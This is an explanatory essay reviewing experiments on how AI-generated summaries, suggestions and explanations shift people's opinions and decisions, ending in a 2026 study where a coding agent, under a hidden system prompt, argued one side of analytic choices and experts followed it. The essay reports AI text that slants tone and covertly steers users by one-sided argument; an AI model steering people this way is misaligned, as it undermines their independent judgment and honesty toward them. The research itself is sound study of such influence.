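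The researchers then tested whether a change of tone affects what people buy. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that they recruited 70 people to read about products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants read either an original review, which was neutral or negative, or a model's summary that made it positive. They said they would buy the product in 83.7% of cases after reading a summary and 52.3% after reading an original, according to Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something*. They would also pay 4.5% more for the same product after reading a summary.

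Alessa and colleagues say people were 32% more likely to buy after reading the summaries. But the difference was about 31 percentage points, which means the summaries made a purchase 60% more likely.

This large effect comes from an extreme test, which used summaries picked because they had changed the tone a great deal. The earlier version gives the direction of each change for four models. In those models, only about 4% of review summaries went from neutral or negative to positive. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably put buyers off.

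The participants also spent no money. The summaries were shorter than the originals as well as more positive, and a third group reading short, faithful summaries would have shown how much of the effect came from length. The reported chi-squared value of 78 is higher than a comparison of 70 people could produce, so the researchers must have counted each person's several decisions separately. This exaggerates the certainty of the result, although such a wide gap would probably still be significant in a stricter test.

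The main reason not to apply the result to the bus manager is that these summaries were wrong. Someone who wants a radio after reading that it is good, when its reviewer thought it was poor, is responding sensibly to false information.

Alessa and colleagues also made a measurement closer to the manager's case, counting how often a summary resembled the first third of its source noticeably more than the middle third. This happened in 10.12% of cases. If a review opens with praise and ends with complaints, a summary like this could be accurate in every sentence and still leave a better impression than the review does. The purchase experiment did not test such summaries separately.

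### Accurate summaries of the same events

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested factually correct summaries. Their 1,912 American participants each read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and a series of student protests in 1968 that led American universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

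The researchers assigned each participant at random to one of four versions. One came from Wikipedia. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, wrote the other three. For the default version, the researchers told it only to act as a historian and teacher. For the liberal and conservative versions, they gave it a set of political opinions from survey data.

After each summary, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

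| Version | Average opinion | Effect size compared with Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The effect size here is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. An effect of 0.14 is small. If you picked one reader of the default version and one reader of Wikipedia at random, the first would be more liberal about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the texts had no effect.

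The default version is the most interesting because nobody had asked for a slant, but its result is also the least secure. When Shu and colleagues looked at liberal, moderate and conservative readers separately, they found no significant difference between the default version and Wikipedia in any group. This could be because small effects are harder to detect in smaller groups. But they also found moderate evidence in a further analysis that there was no difference within the groups, which is harder to reconcile with the overall result.

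The evidence for the deliberately slanted versions is stronger. The liberal version moved all three groups of readers by about 0.2 points. The conservative version moved conservative readers by 0.17 points and had no significant effect on the others. Shu and colleagues suggest that the liberal instruction may have matched GPT-4o's existing lean, while the conservative instruction worked against it. They also found that GPT-4o wrote liberal-framed summaries of many similar events by default, including anti-union protests and race riots, but didn't test how people responded to those summaries.

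So accurate text can shift opinions, at least when someone has slanted it. The shifts were small, and the researchers measured opinions right after the reading, not later behavior. Amsalem and Zoizner found that framing tends to affect behavior much less than opinions. Modest effects could compound in people who often ask chatbots for facts, as AlphaGalileo's press release about the study, *AI's hidden bias*, suggests, but an experiment with a single reading session can't confirm this.

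### The same information in different words

Two accurate summaries of a strike can differ both in which facts they include and in how they word them. Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two differences in *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models*. They use *rhetorical misalignment* for cases in which a model presents information in a way that leads people to make worse decisions than they could have made with that information.

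Their formal definition imagines a clinician who has to decide whether to give a treatment that may or may not work. It compares three expected payoffs, meaning average results over many patients:

- R₀ is what the clinician achieves without the model.
- R* is what a perfectly rational reader would achieve with the model's message. This reader takes in all the information, revises their beliefs by Bayes' rule (the formula for updating a probability on new evidence) and chooses the action with the best expected result.
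- R is what a real clinician achieves with the same message, when its wording may affect what they believe and how they weigh the outcomes.

Rhetorical misalignment occurs when R is lower than R*. The model's information is worth R − R₀ but could have been worth R* − R₀, so the loss is R* − R.

Suppose a successful treatment is worth 10, a failed one is worth −10, and doing nothing is worth 0. A clinician who thinks the treatment has a 40% chance of working would do nothing, because the expected value of treating is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2. A language model has information that raises the chance to 70% for this patient, which makes the expected value 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 10 = 4. If the model's summary emphasizes the three patients in ten for whom the treatment fails, and this puts the clinician off treating, the value stays at 0 even though the information was correct.

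This definition works when everyone agrees on the payoffs, but in the bus manager's case nobody has settled how much a frightening wait counts against a late bus. If new buses and better lighting would be equally valuable, a summary that moves the manager from one to the other doesn't lower the payoff. There is then no misalignment under the definition, even though the wording decided how the operator spent its money. If people disagree about the values, R* depends on whose values go into the calculation.

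Cheng and colleagues recruited 162 people who reported medical training or clinical experience. The study used 363 multiple-choice questions from the United States medical licensing examination, each with a single correct answer. Participants answered a question, read an analysis by one of eight models, and could then change their answer. Each person did this for about six questions, which gave 939 results.

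The analyses raised the overall share of correct answers from 45.7% to 57.5%. But on average across the models, participants changed a correct answer to a wrong one in 2.81% of cases. The rate was 2.4% for GPT-5.1, zero for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 6.6% for the worst of the small models. Of the participants who started with the correct answer and then read an analysis that also reached it, 5.6% still switched to a wrong one.

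One participant had correctly judged that a patient with earwax had no other health problem, since the patient reported hearing well. After reading in the model's analysis that the wax might be causing undiagnosed hearing loss, the participant changed the answer. Cheng and colleagues see this as consistent with loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. The change could also be an ordinary response to a new consideration. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because the analyses gave participants new information as well as new wording.

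To hold the information constant, the researchers replaced the people with simulations and had each model present the same pool of medical claims in its own words. Another language model, DeepSeek-V3.1, then read what the models wrote in two roles, one instructed to reason by Bayes' rule and the other to show common human biases such as anchoring. If the two roles gave different answers, the wording might have caused the difference.

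When the small Llama-3.1-8B was the writer, the two roles disagreed on 14.6% of questions, and the biased role was right less often (74.0% against 80.1%). When GPT-5.1 was the writer, they disagreed on only 1.1%. When the models could also choose which facts to include, disagreement rose from 1.1% to 9.9% for GPT-5.1 and from 0.8% to 11.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the stronger models, the choice of facts seems to have mattered more than the phrasing.

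That would fit the bus complaints, where the order of two sentences probably matters less than whether the summary mentions the 50 mixed complaints. But it rests on a simulated reader that researchers had told to be biased, and nobody knows how closely such a reader resembles a clinician. Cheng and colleagues conclude that language alone can lead people to worse decisions, but although they ran an experiment with people, they isolated the effect of language only in one without human participants.

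There is more direct evidence that switching between equivalent wordings changes the decisions people make through a chatbot. Pilli and Nallur (2026) observed this framing effect when they gave 1,648 participants six classic decision tasks through a chatbot. Participants found the dialogues that had been made more complex more mentally demanding, and the extra load strengthened some of the biases. This suggests that a long, involved conversation with a model might make a person more susceptible to its wording than a short answer would, though the tasks were standard laboratory problems.

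### Slanted suggestions, and warnings that don't help

The largest of the four studies used deliberately slanted text. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues first reported it in a 2024 preprint, *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, and *Science Advances* published it in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. The study consists of two experiments with 2,582 participants in total, both preregistered, meaning the researchers filed their plans in advance.

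In one study, participants wrote about issues such as the death penalty, standardised testing and whether felons should vote. Some of them wrote with an AI assistant that suggested how to continue, which the researchers had set up to favour one side. In a survey afterwards, these participants' attitudes were closer to the assistant's side, while a control group showed no such shift.

Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* puts the shift at roughly half a point on a five-point scale, though this is a news digest's rounded figure. If that is about right, the shift was more than twice as large as the one the liberal history summaries produced, but the two studies asked about different issues.

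Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that the suggestions also had a stronger effect than ready-written arguments. One explanation is that people who accept a suggestion are partly writing the biased view themselves, and writing a view down can change what a person believes. This can't fully explain the effect, because Scientific American reports that attitudes also shifted among people who used none of the suggested text. Reading a suggestion and thinking about how to respond may be enough to change attitudes.

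In the second experiment, the researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others about it afterwards. Neither message significantly reduced the shift. As Unsung's *Their attitudes about the issues still shifted* quotes the paper, the researchers had based the messages on ones in real AI applications. Mor Naaman, the senior author, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". (Strictly, a reduction that isn't significant could still be a small one.)

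The researchers hadn't expected the warnings to fail, since warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier studies. One possible reason is that people warned about false claims can look for them, but a slanted suggestion need not contain any. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and that most firmly denied it had influenced them. Even people who believe a warning have to work out which way and how far the text has moved them before they can correct for it.

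The bus manager would have the same problem. A line under the summary saying that AI can make mistakes might lead the manager to check the figures, but checking them would, if anything, make the summary more convincing.

The experiments show that people's attitudes can shift toward a writing assistant's bias without their noticing, and that a standard warning does little to prevent this. They don't show that ordinary writing assistants shift attitudes by half a point, because the researchers chose the bias and participants were writing short texts on political questions.

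### Every summary selects

A peer reviewer of Alessa and colleagues' paper objected that summarising always involves choosing what to emphasise, so a change of tone or emphasis might be reasonable editorial judgement. The reviewer also pointed out that the researchers hadn't compared the models with human summarisers. Without that comparison, the study can't show whether a model's summaries are more slanted than those an assistant in the bus operator's office would write.

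Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen texts where editorial judgement should hardly apply, because a summary of a product review should keep the reviewer's opinion and every part of an interview is equally valid. The senior reviewer who weighed up the reports accepted this for product reviews but not for interviews, where, if it were true, "there would be no point in summarization". The researchers answered the point about human summarisers by saying that companies use models at a scale where human summaries aren't feasible, so what matters is whether the models' biases are acceptable. This is a fair point about millions of product reviews, but it is less convincing for a manager with 200 complaints, who could ask a colleague to read them.

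The objection applies to all four studies, because each had to compare the model's text with something.

| Study | Compared with | What else might explain a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Alessa and colleagues | The original review | The summary is shorter |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia | Wikipedia may have its own lean |
| Cheng and colleagues (people) | The participant's first answer | The analysis adds information |
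| Cheng and colleagues (simulation) | The same claims in neutral wording | Neutral wording may weaken a claim |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Writing without the biased suggestions | The suggestions add arguments |

Wikipedia is a sensible comparison for Shu and colleagues to use, since many people would otherwise read it, but its editors also decide what to include. The 0.1-point gap shows that the two texts had different effects. The gap would be the same if GPT-4o's version were balanced and Wikipedia's leaned conservative. The researchers' analysis of how GPT-4o frames events supports their interpretation, but the opinion scores can't establish it.

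Cheng and colleagues tried to construct neutral text directly by having a model rewrite claims in a neutral style, which was difficult because the rewrites sometimes weakened the claims. For example, "a perfect match for Gilbert Syndrome" became "consistent with Gilbert syndrome", which is calmer but also weaker, because symptoms can be consistent with several conditions. Another rewrite changed "pathognomonic", meaning that a sign is enough to settle a diagnosis, to "characteristic", meaning only that the sign points towards it. A clinician who reacted differently to the two versions might therefore be responding to the change in meaning rather than the change in tone.

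"70% of patients improve" and "30% of patients experience adverse effects" are different facts, because a patient who doesn't improve hasn't necessarily suffered an adverse effect. One paper's introductory example wrongly presents them as two descriptions of the same data.

Researchers can measure the influence of wording by comparing two versions of a text, even if neither is neutral. Tversky and Kahneman compared two descriptions of their disease problem, one in lives saved and one in deaths, so they didn't have to decide which was neutral. The history experiment allows a similar comparison. Average opinion was 3.36 after the conservative version and 3.67 after the liberal one, and this gap of 0.31 doesn't depend on whether Wikipedia's version is neutral.

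The same method could work for the bus complaints. Suppose 100 managers read the accurate summary that starts with lateness, and another 100 read the accurate summary that starts with safety. If 70 managers in the first group chose buses and only 45 in the second did, the choice of summary would have changed the decision for about a quarter of them. Nobody would need to say which summary was neutral to make this comparison, but it wouldn't show which one was better.

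## Anchoring, persuasion and deference told apart

Giving two groups of managers different summaries would show whether the summary changed their decisions, but not how. A manager who bought buses after reading about lateness may have been persuaded by the argument for punctuality, deferred to the model on the assumption that it knew best, or stayed anchored to the first account of the complaints they read. The decision is the same in each case, but different things would have changed the manager's mind. A good argument for better lighting might sway a manager who was weighing arguments, but would do little to sway one who wasn't.

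*Anchoring* is the influence of a first answer on later judgement, as in the wheel-of-fortune experiment. *Persuasion* is a change of judgement caused by the reasons someone offers. *Deference* is adopting a reading because of who or what gave it, without weighing the reasons.

Asking managers why they bought buses would only partly distinguish anchoring, persuasion and deference. A deferring manager might admit to following the model's answer. A persuaded manager would give a reason about passengers, but an anchored manager would probably do the same and sincerely believe it. In the study by Williams-Ceci and colleagues, most people who wrote with the biased assistant firmly denied that it had influenced them. Experiments are therefore more informative than people's own accounts.

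It makes sense to defer to an adviser with a good record on the same kind of question. Persuasion can be harmful, because the reasons may all come from one side.

### A test for each kind of influence

Researchers can test for anchoring by telling the manager that a coin toss picked the reading. The toss carries no information about the complaints, so it gives the manager no reason to favour that reading. If the manager's judgement still shifts towards it, the shift is anchoring.

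This test is harder to run with a reading than with a number from a wheel. "110 complaints mention lateness" is true even if a coin flip put it in the summary, so a manager should go on using it after hearing about the coin. The experimenter therefore has to give everyone the same facts first, including the 50 mixed complaints, and then add the reading without any argument for it. The Williams-Ceci experiment came close to this test by warning people about the assistant's bias, and their attitudes still shifted. But the assistant's suggestions also contained arguments, which people may have still found convincing after the warning.

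Researchers can test for one-sided persuasion by giving readers an equally good case for the other reading. If the first case worked only because readers had heard nothing from the other side, its effect should disappear. Readers of a model's answer rarely get this second case. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) point out in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* that users have to decide whether to trust a model's answer with the help of the reasoning that comes with it.

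The two cases have to be equally strong. An experimenter could check this by showing each case alone to a separate group and seeing whether both shift people's judgements by about the same amount. Half of the people who read both cases should read them in the opposite order. Otherwise the experimenter might mistake the effect of coming first for a difference in strength.

To test for deference, an experimenter can remove the model's reasons. If "buy buses" sways people as much alone as it does with a page of argument, the argument had no effect. But a recommendation without reasons can also act as an anchor, so the experimenter needs to compare it with the same recommendation chosen by a coin flip.

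Even if the reasons add to the effect, that doesn't prove persuasion, because a long, fluent explanation can make an adviser seem competent to someone who hasn't followed it. A study can test for this by including an empty explanation, such as "Passengers mainly want punctual buses, because punctuality is what matters most to them." If that works as well as a real reason, people are responding to the presence of an explanation rather than its content.

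### The tests on the bus complaints

Suppose an experimenter shows many managers all the ways of counting the mixed complaints, then randomly assigns the managers to five groups. The percentages here are invented.

| What the managers read after the counts | Share who choose buses |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 50% |
| "Passengers mainly want punctual buses", picked by a coin toss they watched | 55% |
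| The same sentence, from the model | 65% |
| The same sentence from the model, with its reasons | 80% |
| All of that, plus an equally good case for lighting | 66% |

The sentence picked by coin toss adds 5 points, which is anchoring. Learning that the sentence came from the model adds another 10, which is deference. The model's reasons add 15 more. Presenting the case for lighting cancels nearly all of those 15 points, so that part of the effect was one-sided persuasion.

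In this example, half of the 30-point effect needed no reasons, and that half remains after the managers have read both sides. Support for buses falls from 80% to 66%, which is still 16 points higher than if the model had said nothing. An operator who saw only the fall might mistake it for a sign that the managers were now making up their own minds.

Subtracting one row from another assumes that the influences add up, which they may not. For example, a manager who defers to the model might not read its reasons. To have a good chance of detecting a difference of 5 points, the experimenter would also need roughly 1,600 managers in each group, far more than most of the experiments below had in total. None of those experiments ran all the tests, and none told people that a reading had been picked at random.

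### Why a measure of distance doesn't fit

The weight of advice, the usual measure of how far advice moves a person, has a simple formula:

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) ÷ (advice − initial judgement)

A manager who raises buses' share of the money from 40% to 60% after the model advises 80% gives the advice a weight of (60 − 40) ÷ (80 − 40) = 0.5. A weight of 0 means the manager didn't move, and a weight of 1 means the manager fully adopted the advice. If the manager reacts against the advice and drops to 30%, the weight is −0.25. If the manager had already planned on 80%, the weight is undefined because the formula divides by zero, even though the advice may have made the manager more confident.

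The formula works only for answers that lie on a scale, such as budget shares, so it can't be applied to interpretations. There is no halfway point between "passengers mainly want punctual buses" and "passengers are afraid at the stop". If a manager hears the first and concludes that the real problem is the evening service, the formula can't describe the direction in which the manager's view has moved.

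Converting interpretations into budget shares makes them measurable but can hide a change of mind. A manager might give buses 40% both before and after the model's advice, first because delays are annoying and then because punctual buses shorten the wait in the dark. The weight of advice would be zero, even though the manager now understands the problem differently. The formula also requires an initial judgement, which someone who asks a model what a pile of complaints is about may not have yet. Even when the formula works, a weight of 0.5 could come from anchoring, persuasion or deference.

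### Physicians who adapted weak advice

Treatment plans are easier to place on a scale than readings, which let Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) measure partial acceptance of advice in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the researchers arranged its possible treatments on a grid, with the amount of fluid along one side and the use of vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) along the other. A physician's plan could match the advice, be one step away from it, or be further off.

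The advice came from a system that finds similar past patients and ranks treatments by how many of the patients who received them died. The system isn't a language model. The researchers gave 228 American critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with advice on all but one. Some physicians saw a single recommended treatment, others saw two or three options to consider, and others saw options to avoid. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment, and one to four treatments per patient shared the top rating.

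| Advice | Physicians chose a top-rated treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | |
| Recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice significantly improved the physicians' performance. But those who saw a recommended treatment did significantly better than those who saw options to avoid, and much better than the recommendations alone would have done.

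Physicians chose the system's recommended plan 26.8% of the time when they saw the recommendation and 8.0% of the time when they did not. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor recommendations, which is what deference or anchoring would produce.

Other physicians moved only part of the way. When the recommendation was poor, the share choosing a neighbouring plan rose from 25.5% without advice to 38.8% with it, an increase that chance could explain. When the recommendation was good, the share fell from 48.7% to 21.3%. The difference between these changes was statistically significant. Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that unexpected advice made physicians reconsider the case. One physician wrote that the system "made me spend more time thinking about the patient".

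This isn't clearly persuasion, because the system offered no argument, or deference, because the physicians changed what it recommended. Anchoring could explain part of it. A physician who started from the recommendation and adjusted too little would also end up one step away. When the advice was poor, neighbouring plans were far more likely than distant ones to have the top rating, so even careless adjustment would have scored well. But anchored physicians should also have chosen plans next to the good recommendations, and that became less common. The study had only six cases, so the pattern may partly reflect the particular patients.

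Adding alternatives may not fix one-sided advice. Physicians who saw a list of treatment options to consider chose one of them much more often than unaided physicians did (38.5% against 15.6%), with no significant difference between good and poor options. One complained that it was "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence". The list didn't include a case for each treatment, so we can't tell from the study how physicians would have responded to two well-argued readings.

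### What reasons add to a bare recommendation

A field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for projects with a social purpose, comes closest to the test for deference. In 2024, 72 experts and 156 community screeners assessed 48 entries to a global health competition. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation from GPT-4 to pass or fail an entry, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

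*The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an early report of the experiment, found that screeners with AI were 9 percentage points more likely to reject an entry. On objective criteria, which concern facts screeners can check, it made no significant difference to how often they followed the model whether the model gave a rationale. On subjective criteria, they followed the model 12 points more often when it gave one. This held for both experts and non-experts.

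The experiments' finding on subjective criteria is probably the most relevant one to the bus manager, whose decision also depends on a judgement that nobody can look up. It suggests that reasons have the most influence where people have the least to check them against. It doesn't settle whether the reasons persuaded the screeners or just made the model look more authoritative, because nobody read an equally good case for the opposite verdict. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post about a 2026 version of the study, the researchers suggest testing a system that gives reasons both for and against an entry.

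According to the same post, screeners agreed with the model's verdict about 75% of the time whether or not they saw a rationale, compared with 54% for screeners who worked without AI. If these second-hand figures are right, most of the model's influence did not depend on screeners seeing its reasons. This influence looks like deference, but some of it could be anchoring, and some could be a sensible response to a second opinion.

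Two versions of the study differ on whether the explanations made decisions worse. The conference version, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues' *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it, and that explanations brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the later version as finding that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without explanations. With explanations, people more often followed the model in rejecting entries that an expert panel would have kept. The later version describes the same number of evaluators and the same three conditions, so the difference probably comes from the analysis, not new data. In both versions, explanations made people more likely to follow the model but did not improve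 their decisions.

"Better" here means closer to the expert panel's view, which is a reasonable standard for factual criteria. But when a criterion is subjective, the panel's view is another judgement, and a screener who departed from it after reading the model's rationale wasn't necessarily wrong.

How people read the reasons also matters. Lane and colleagues tracked screeners' mouse clicks and found that those who engaged more with a recommendation to reject an entry on objective grounds were more likely to overrule it, especially when it came with a rationale. People who already doubted the recommendation may have clicked more, so this doesn't show that close reading causes disagreement. The 2026 version of the paper, as Wright quotes it, puts more emphasis on the opposite problem, that people read the model's text instead of checking for themselves.

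Eye tracking in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) supports the same conclusion. People planning nurses' shifts welcomed explanations of the system's advice, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much of the advice they accepted. However, people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan itself. So an explanation can reduce how much a person looks at the evidence even when it has no measurable effect on the decision.

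People can also find an explanation convincing without changing their decision. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment by Martens and colleagues in which a language model turned technical explanations of another system's predictions into stories. In 93% of cases, general users found the story more convincing than a technical explanation that listed how much each input contributed to the prediction. The stories did not affect whether users' decisions agreed with the system's. Ratings of how persuasive a text seems are therefore a poor substitute for measuring what people decide.

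Some evidence suggests that explanations help. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding an explanation raised the odds of a correct decision by about 16%, or between 2 and 4 percentage points depending on how the advice was presented. The plausible range for the increase in odds ran from nothing to 33%. According to the paper, this isn't evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. If an adviser is usually right, people who follow it more often will make more correct decisions even if they can't spot its mistakes.

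### Lay people, clinicians and vague explanations

Training seems to protect people in some tasks. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, describes a study in which lay people and primary care clinicians looked at images of skin conditions with help from AI. Some saw only the system's prediction and its confidence. Others also saw similar images, a heat map of the important parts of the image, or a language model's explanation.

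AI help made lay people more accurate overall, largely because they deferred to a system that was usually right. They trusted the language model's explanations whether or not these were correct, and were more confident in their wrong answers after reading an explanation. The clinicians resisted incorrect advice and did best when they saw only the prediction.

Lay people also found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This is hard to explain as persuasion, because a vague explanation gives a reader less to weigh. It resembles the effect that the empty explanation in the bus experiment would be used to detect, and suggests that some of what looks like persuasion is deference to something that sounds like an expert.

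People also deferred more if they saw the explanation before attempting a diagnosis. Marzyeh Ghassemi, one of the researchers, describes the influence of AI and its explanations as an anchoring effect. The evidence for anchoring in the narrower sense used here is less clear, because the participants had good reason to give the system's prediction some weight and nobody told them it was random. Someone who sees an answer first may hold on to it, or may not bother to form their own view.

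Orson Xu, the lead author, thinks clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind, while lay people use the explanation to form an opinion. This is plausible, but the groups had different tasks. Lay people decided whether a mole was cancerous, while clinicians had the harder job of naming the diseases an image might show.

In the MIT Solve experiment, however, the rationales influenced experts as much as anyone else. This may be because medical training gives clinicians an answer to compare with the machine's, while expertise in judging projects does so less reliably when the criterion is subjective. If so, twenty years of running buses might help the manager notice a wrong figure, but would help less when the model gives one defensible reading and leaves out another.

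Shaw and Nave use the phrase "cognitive surrender" for a more general habit of handing one's thinking to AI. Ars Technica's *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds* (2026) reports that the 1,372 participants in their experiments accepted faulty AI reasoning 73.2% of the time and overruled it 19.7% of the time. The tasks had right answers, so these figures measure overreliance, but they don't show whether people deferred to the AI or read its faulty reasoning and found it convincing.

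### When advice and reasons come apart

Advisers usually give reasons that support their recommendation. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, separated the two. They gave 121 people a questionnaire about their values and then eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. For each dilemma, three chatbots gave advice. One recommended the option that the person's values favoured, but for reasons that appealed to a competing value. Another appealed to the person's own values but recommended the opposite option. The third matched the person's values in both its recommendation and its reasons.

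When choosing a chatbot for advice, people most often picked the one that shared their values but recommended the opposite option, in 40% of choices. This preference weakened when they considered using the chatbots for new tasks. People wanted no chatbot in 12% of choices when its role was to give advice, compared with 38% when it would act on their behalf.

So people judge an adviser by its reasons as well as by whether it recommends the expected answer. But the experiment measured which adviser people preferred, not whether the advice changed their minds. The researchers also inferred the "favoured" option from the questionnaire. Someone who cares most about family might still want the promotion because the money would help their children, and would then agree with both the reasons and the recommendation of a chatbot that was supposed to disagree with them.

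The design could still help tell persuasion from deference. For a manager who cares most about passengers' fear, the model could justify recommending buses by saying either that delays are the most common complaint or that passengers who hardly have to wait have less time to be afraid. If managers like this one accept the recommendation equally often with either reason, they probably aren't responding to the reasons. If they accept it mainly when the model talks about fear, they are responding to the argument.

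Park and colleagues had 42 people check that readers could recognise the value each reply appealed to, whether or not they shared it. An experimenter using the bus complaints would need a similar check and would have to make sure that the argument about delays was as strong as the one about fear. Otherwise a manager might reject the argument about delays only because it was weaker.

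## The 2026 trial of expert analysts working with an AI agent

The bus manager has no training in data analysis and may not realise that sorting complaints involves a choice. Professional analysts know this, and many now leave the coding and calculation to an AI agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter.

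The post accompanies *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a paper by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin that tests this assumption. The researchers asked 50 practitioners of causal inference (using data to work out what causes what) to evaluate a programme and recommend what to do with it. Each person worked with the coding agent Claude Code, and the researchers had secretly chosen by coin flip which answers that person's agent would argue for. On the analytic choices, participants chose the answer their agent argued for 86% of the time.

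### Five decisions about a farm programme

According to *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), participants worked for about an hour in a browser-based code editor with an agent that ran on Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers gave them made-up data about a programme that sold advice to the members of a fictional farming cooperative. Participants had to estimate how much the advice helped the farms and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme.

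This involved four analytic choices and a final recommendation. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, reproduces Anthropic's list of the options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Which farms the result covers | All members | Enrolled farms only |
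| How to weight the farms | Equally | By production |
| What to recommend | Roll out | Discontinue |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms changed over time with how much the other farms changed. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' results rather than their changes, after allowing for other differences between the groups. Analysts use both methods, but can't fully confirm the assumptions behind either from the data.

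Choices like these can reverse a recommendation. As an invented example, suppose a cooperative has 90 small farms producing 1 tonne each and 10 large farms producing 30 tonnes each. An advice programme raises the small farms' yields by 10% and does nothing for the large ones. If every farm counts equally, the average gain is 9%. If farms count by production, the average gain is 2.3%, because the small farms produce 90 of the 390 tonnes. If the cooperative needed a 5% gain to cover its costs, it would expand the programme under the first weighting and end it under the second. Both analysts would be correct, since the first measured the gain for a typical member and the second measured the gain in the total harvest.

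### Why the researchers flipped coins

If an expert and an agent choose the same method, the agent may have influenced the expert, or both may have had the same good reason for choosing it. Watching experts at work can't separate these explanations. Herdağdelen and colleagues therefore assigned the agent's lean at random, separately for each participant and each decision. This made the lean independent of any good reason to prefer a method such as yield per hectare, so if participants' choices follow the lean, the agent must have influenced them.

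The agent received its leans in a system prompt, instructions that the model gets before the conversation and that the user doesn't see. The instructions told it to argue for the assigned option, but also to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants didn't know that the agent had an assigned lean.

The agent influenced participants by "making the case for only one option", as Cornelißen quotes the paper. It could do this without deceiving anyone. It seldom explained why a competent analyst might prefer the alternative, so a participant who asked about difference-in-differences could get a sound argument for it without learning that there was an equally sound argument against it.

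### What following the agent 86% of the time means

If the agent had no influence, the expected figure would be 50%, whatever the experts' own preferences. Even if all of them would have chosen yield per hectare without help, the coin would have landed on that option for only about half of them.

The paper also reports the result as a difference of 72 percentage points, which comes from the same data. Let *a* be the share of participants who choose an option when the agent leans towards it, and *b* the share who choose it when the agent leans the other way. People in the *b* group follow the agent when they don't choose the option, so with two groups of equal size,

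share who follow the lean = (*a* + 1 − *b*) ÷ 2

and therefore

*a* − *b* = 2 × 0.86 − 1 = 0.72.

For example, 86% of participants might choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it, and 14% when the agent favours yield per cost. If yield per hectare was already the more popular option, the shares might instead be 96% and 24%, which give the same difference.

The 72-point difference is a better measure of influence than the 86%, which includes people who would have made the same choice anyway. If nobody goes against the agent's recommendation just to be contrary, the lean decided about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the participant would have chosen the same option whatever the agent favoured, and the coin matched that option about half the time, which accounts for the other 14 points of the 86%. So about five in six of the choices that matched the lean did so because of it,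 though a single analyst's work doesn't show which ones.

Both figures are averages over the four analytic choices, so they don't by themselves show that the agent influenced all four. If participants had followed the lean every time on three of the choices, an overall rate of 86% would still leave 44% on the fourth, which is no better than chance. The differences between choices matter for interpreting the result because the choices require different knowledge. Choosing a comparison method draws directly on an analyst's training, whereas the right way to weight the farms depends on what the cooperative cares about, and participants had little information on that beyond their instructions.

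Even as an average, 72 points is large compared with the result of the sepsis experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues, where a recommendation made physicians about 19 points more likely to choose the recommended plan. But the two figures don't directly compare how easily physicians and analysts are influenced, because the physicians had more than two treatments to choose from, worked in their own field and received no argument for the advice.

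### Analysts who had already taken a side

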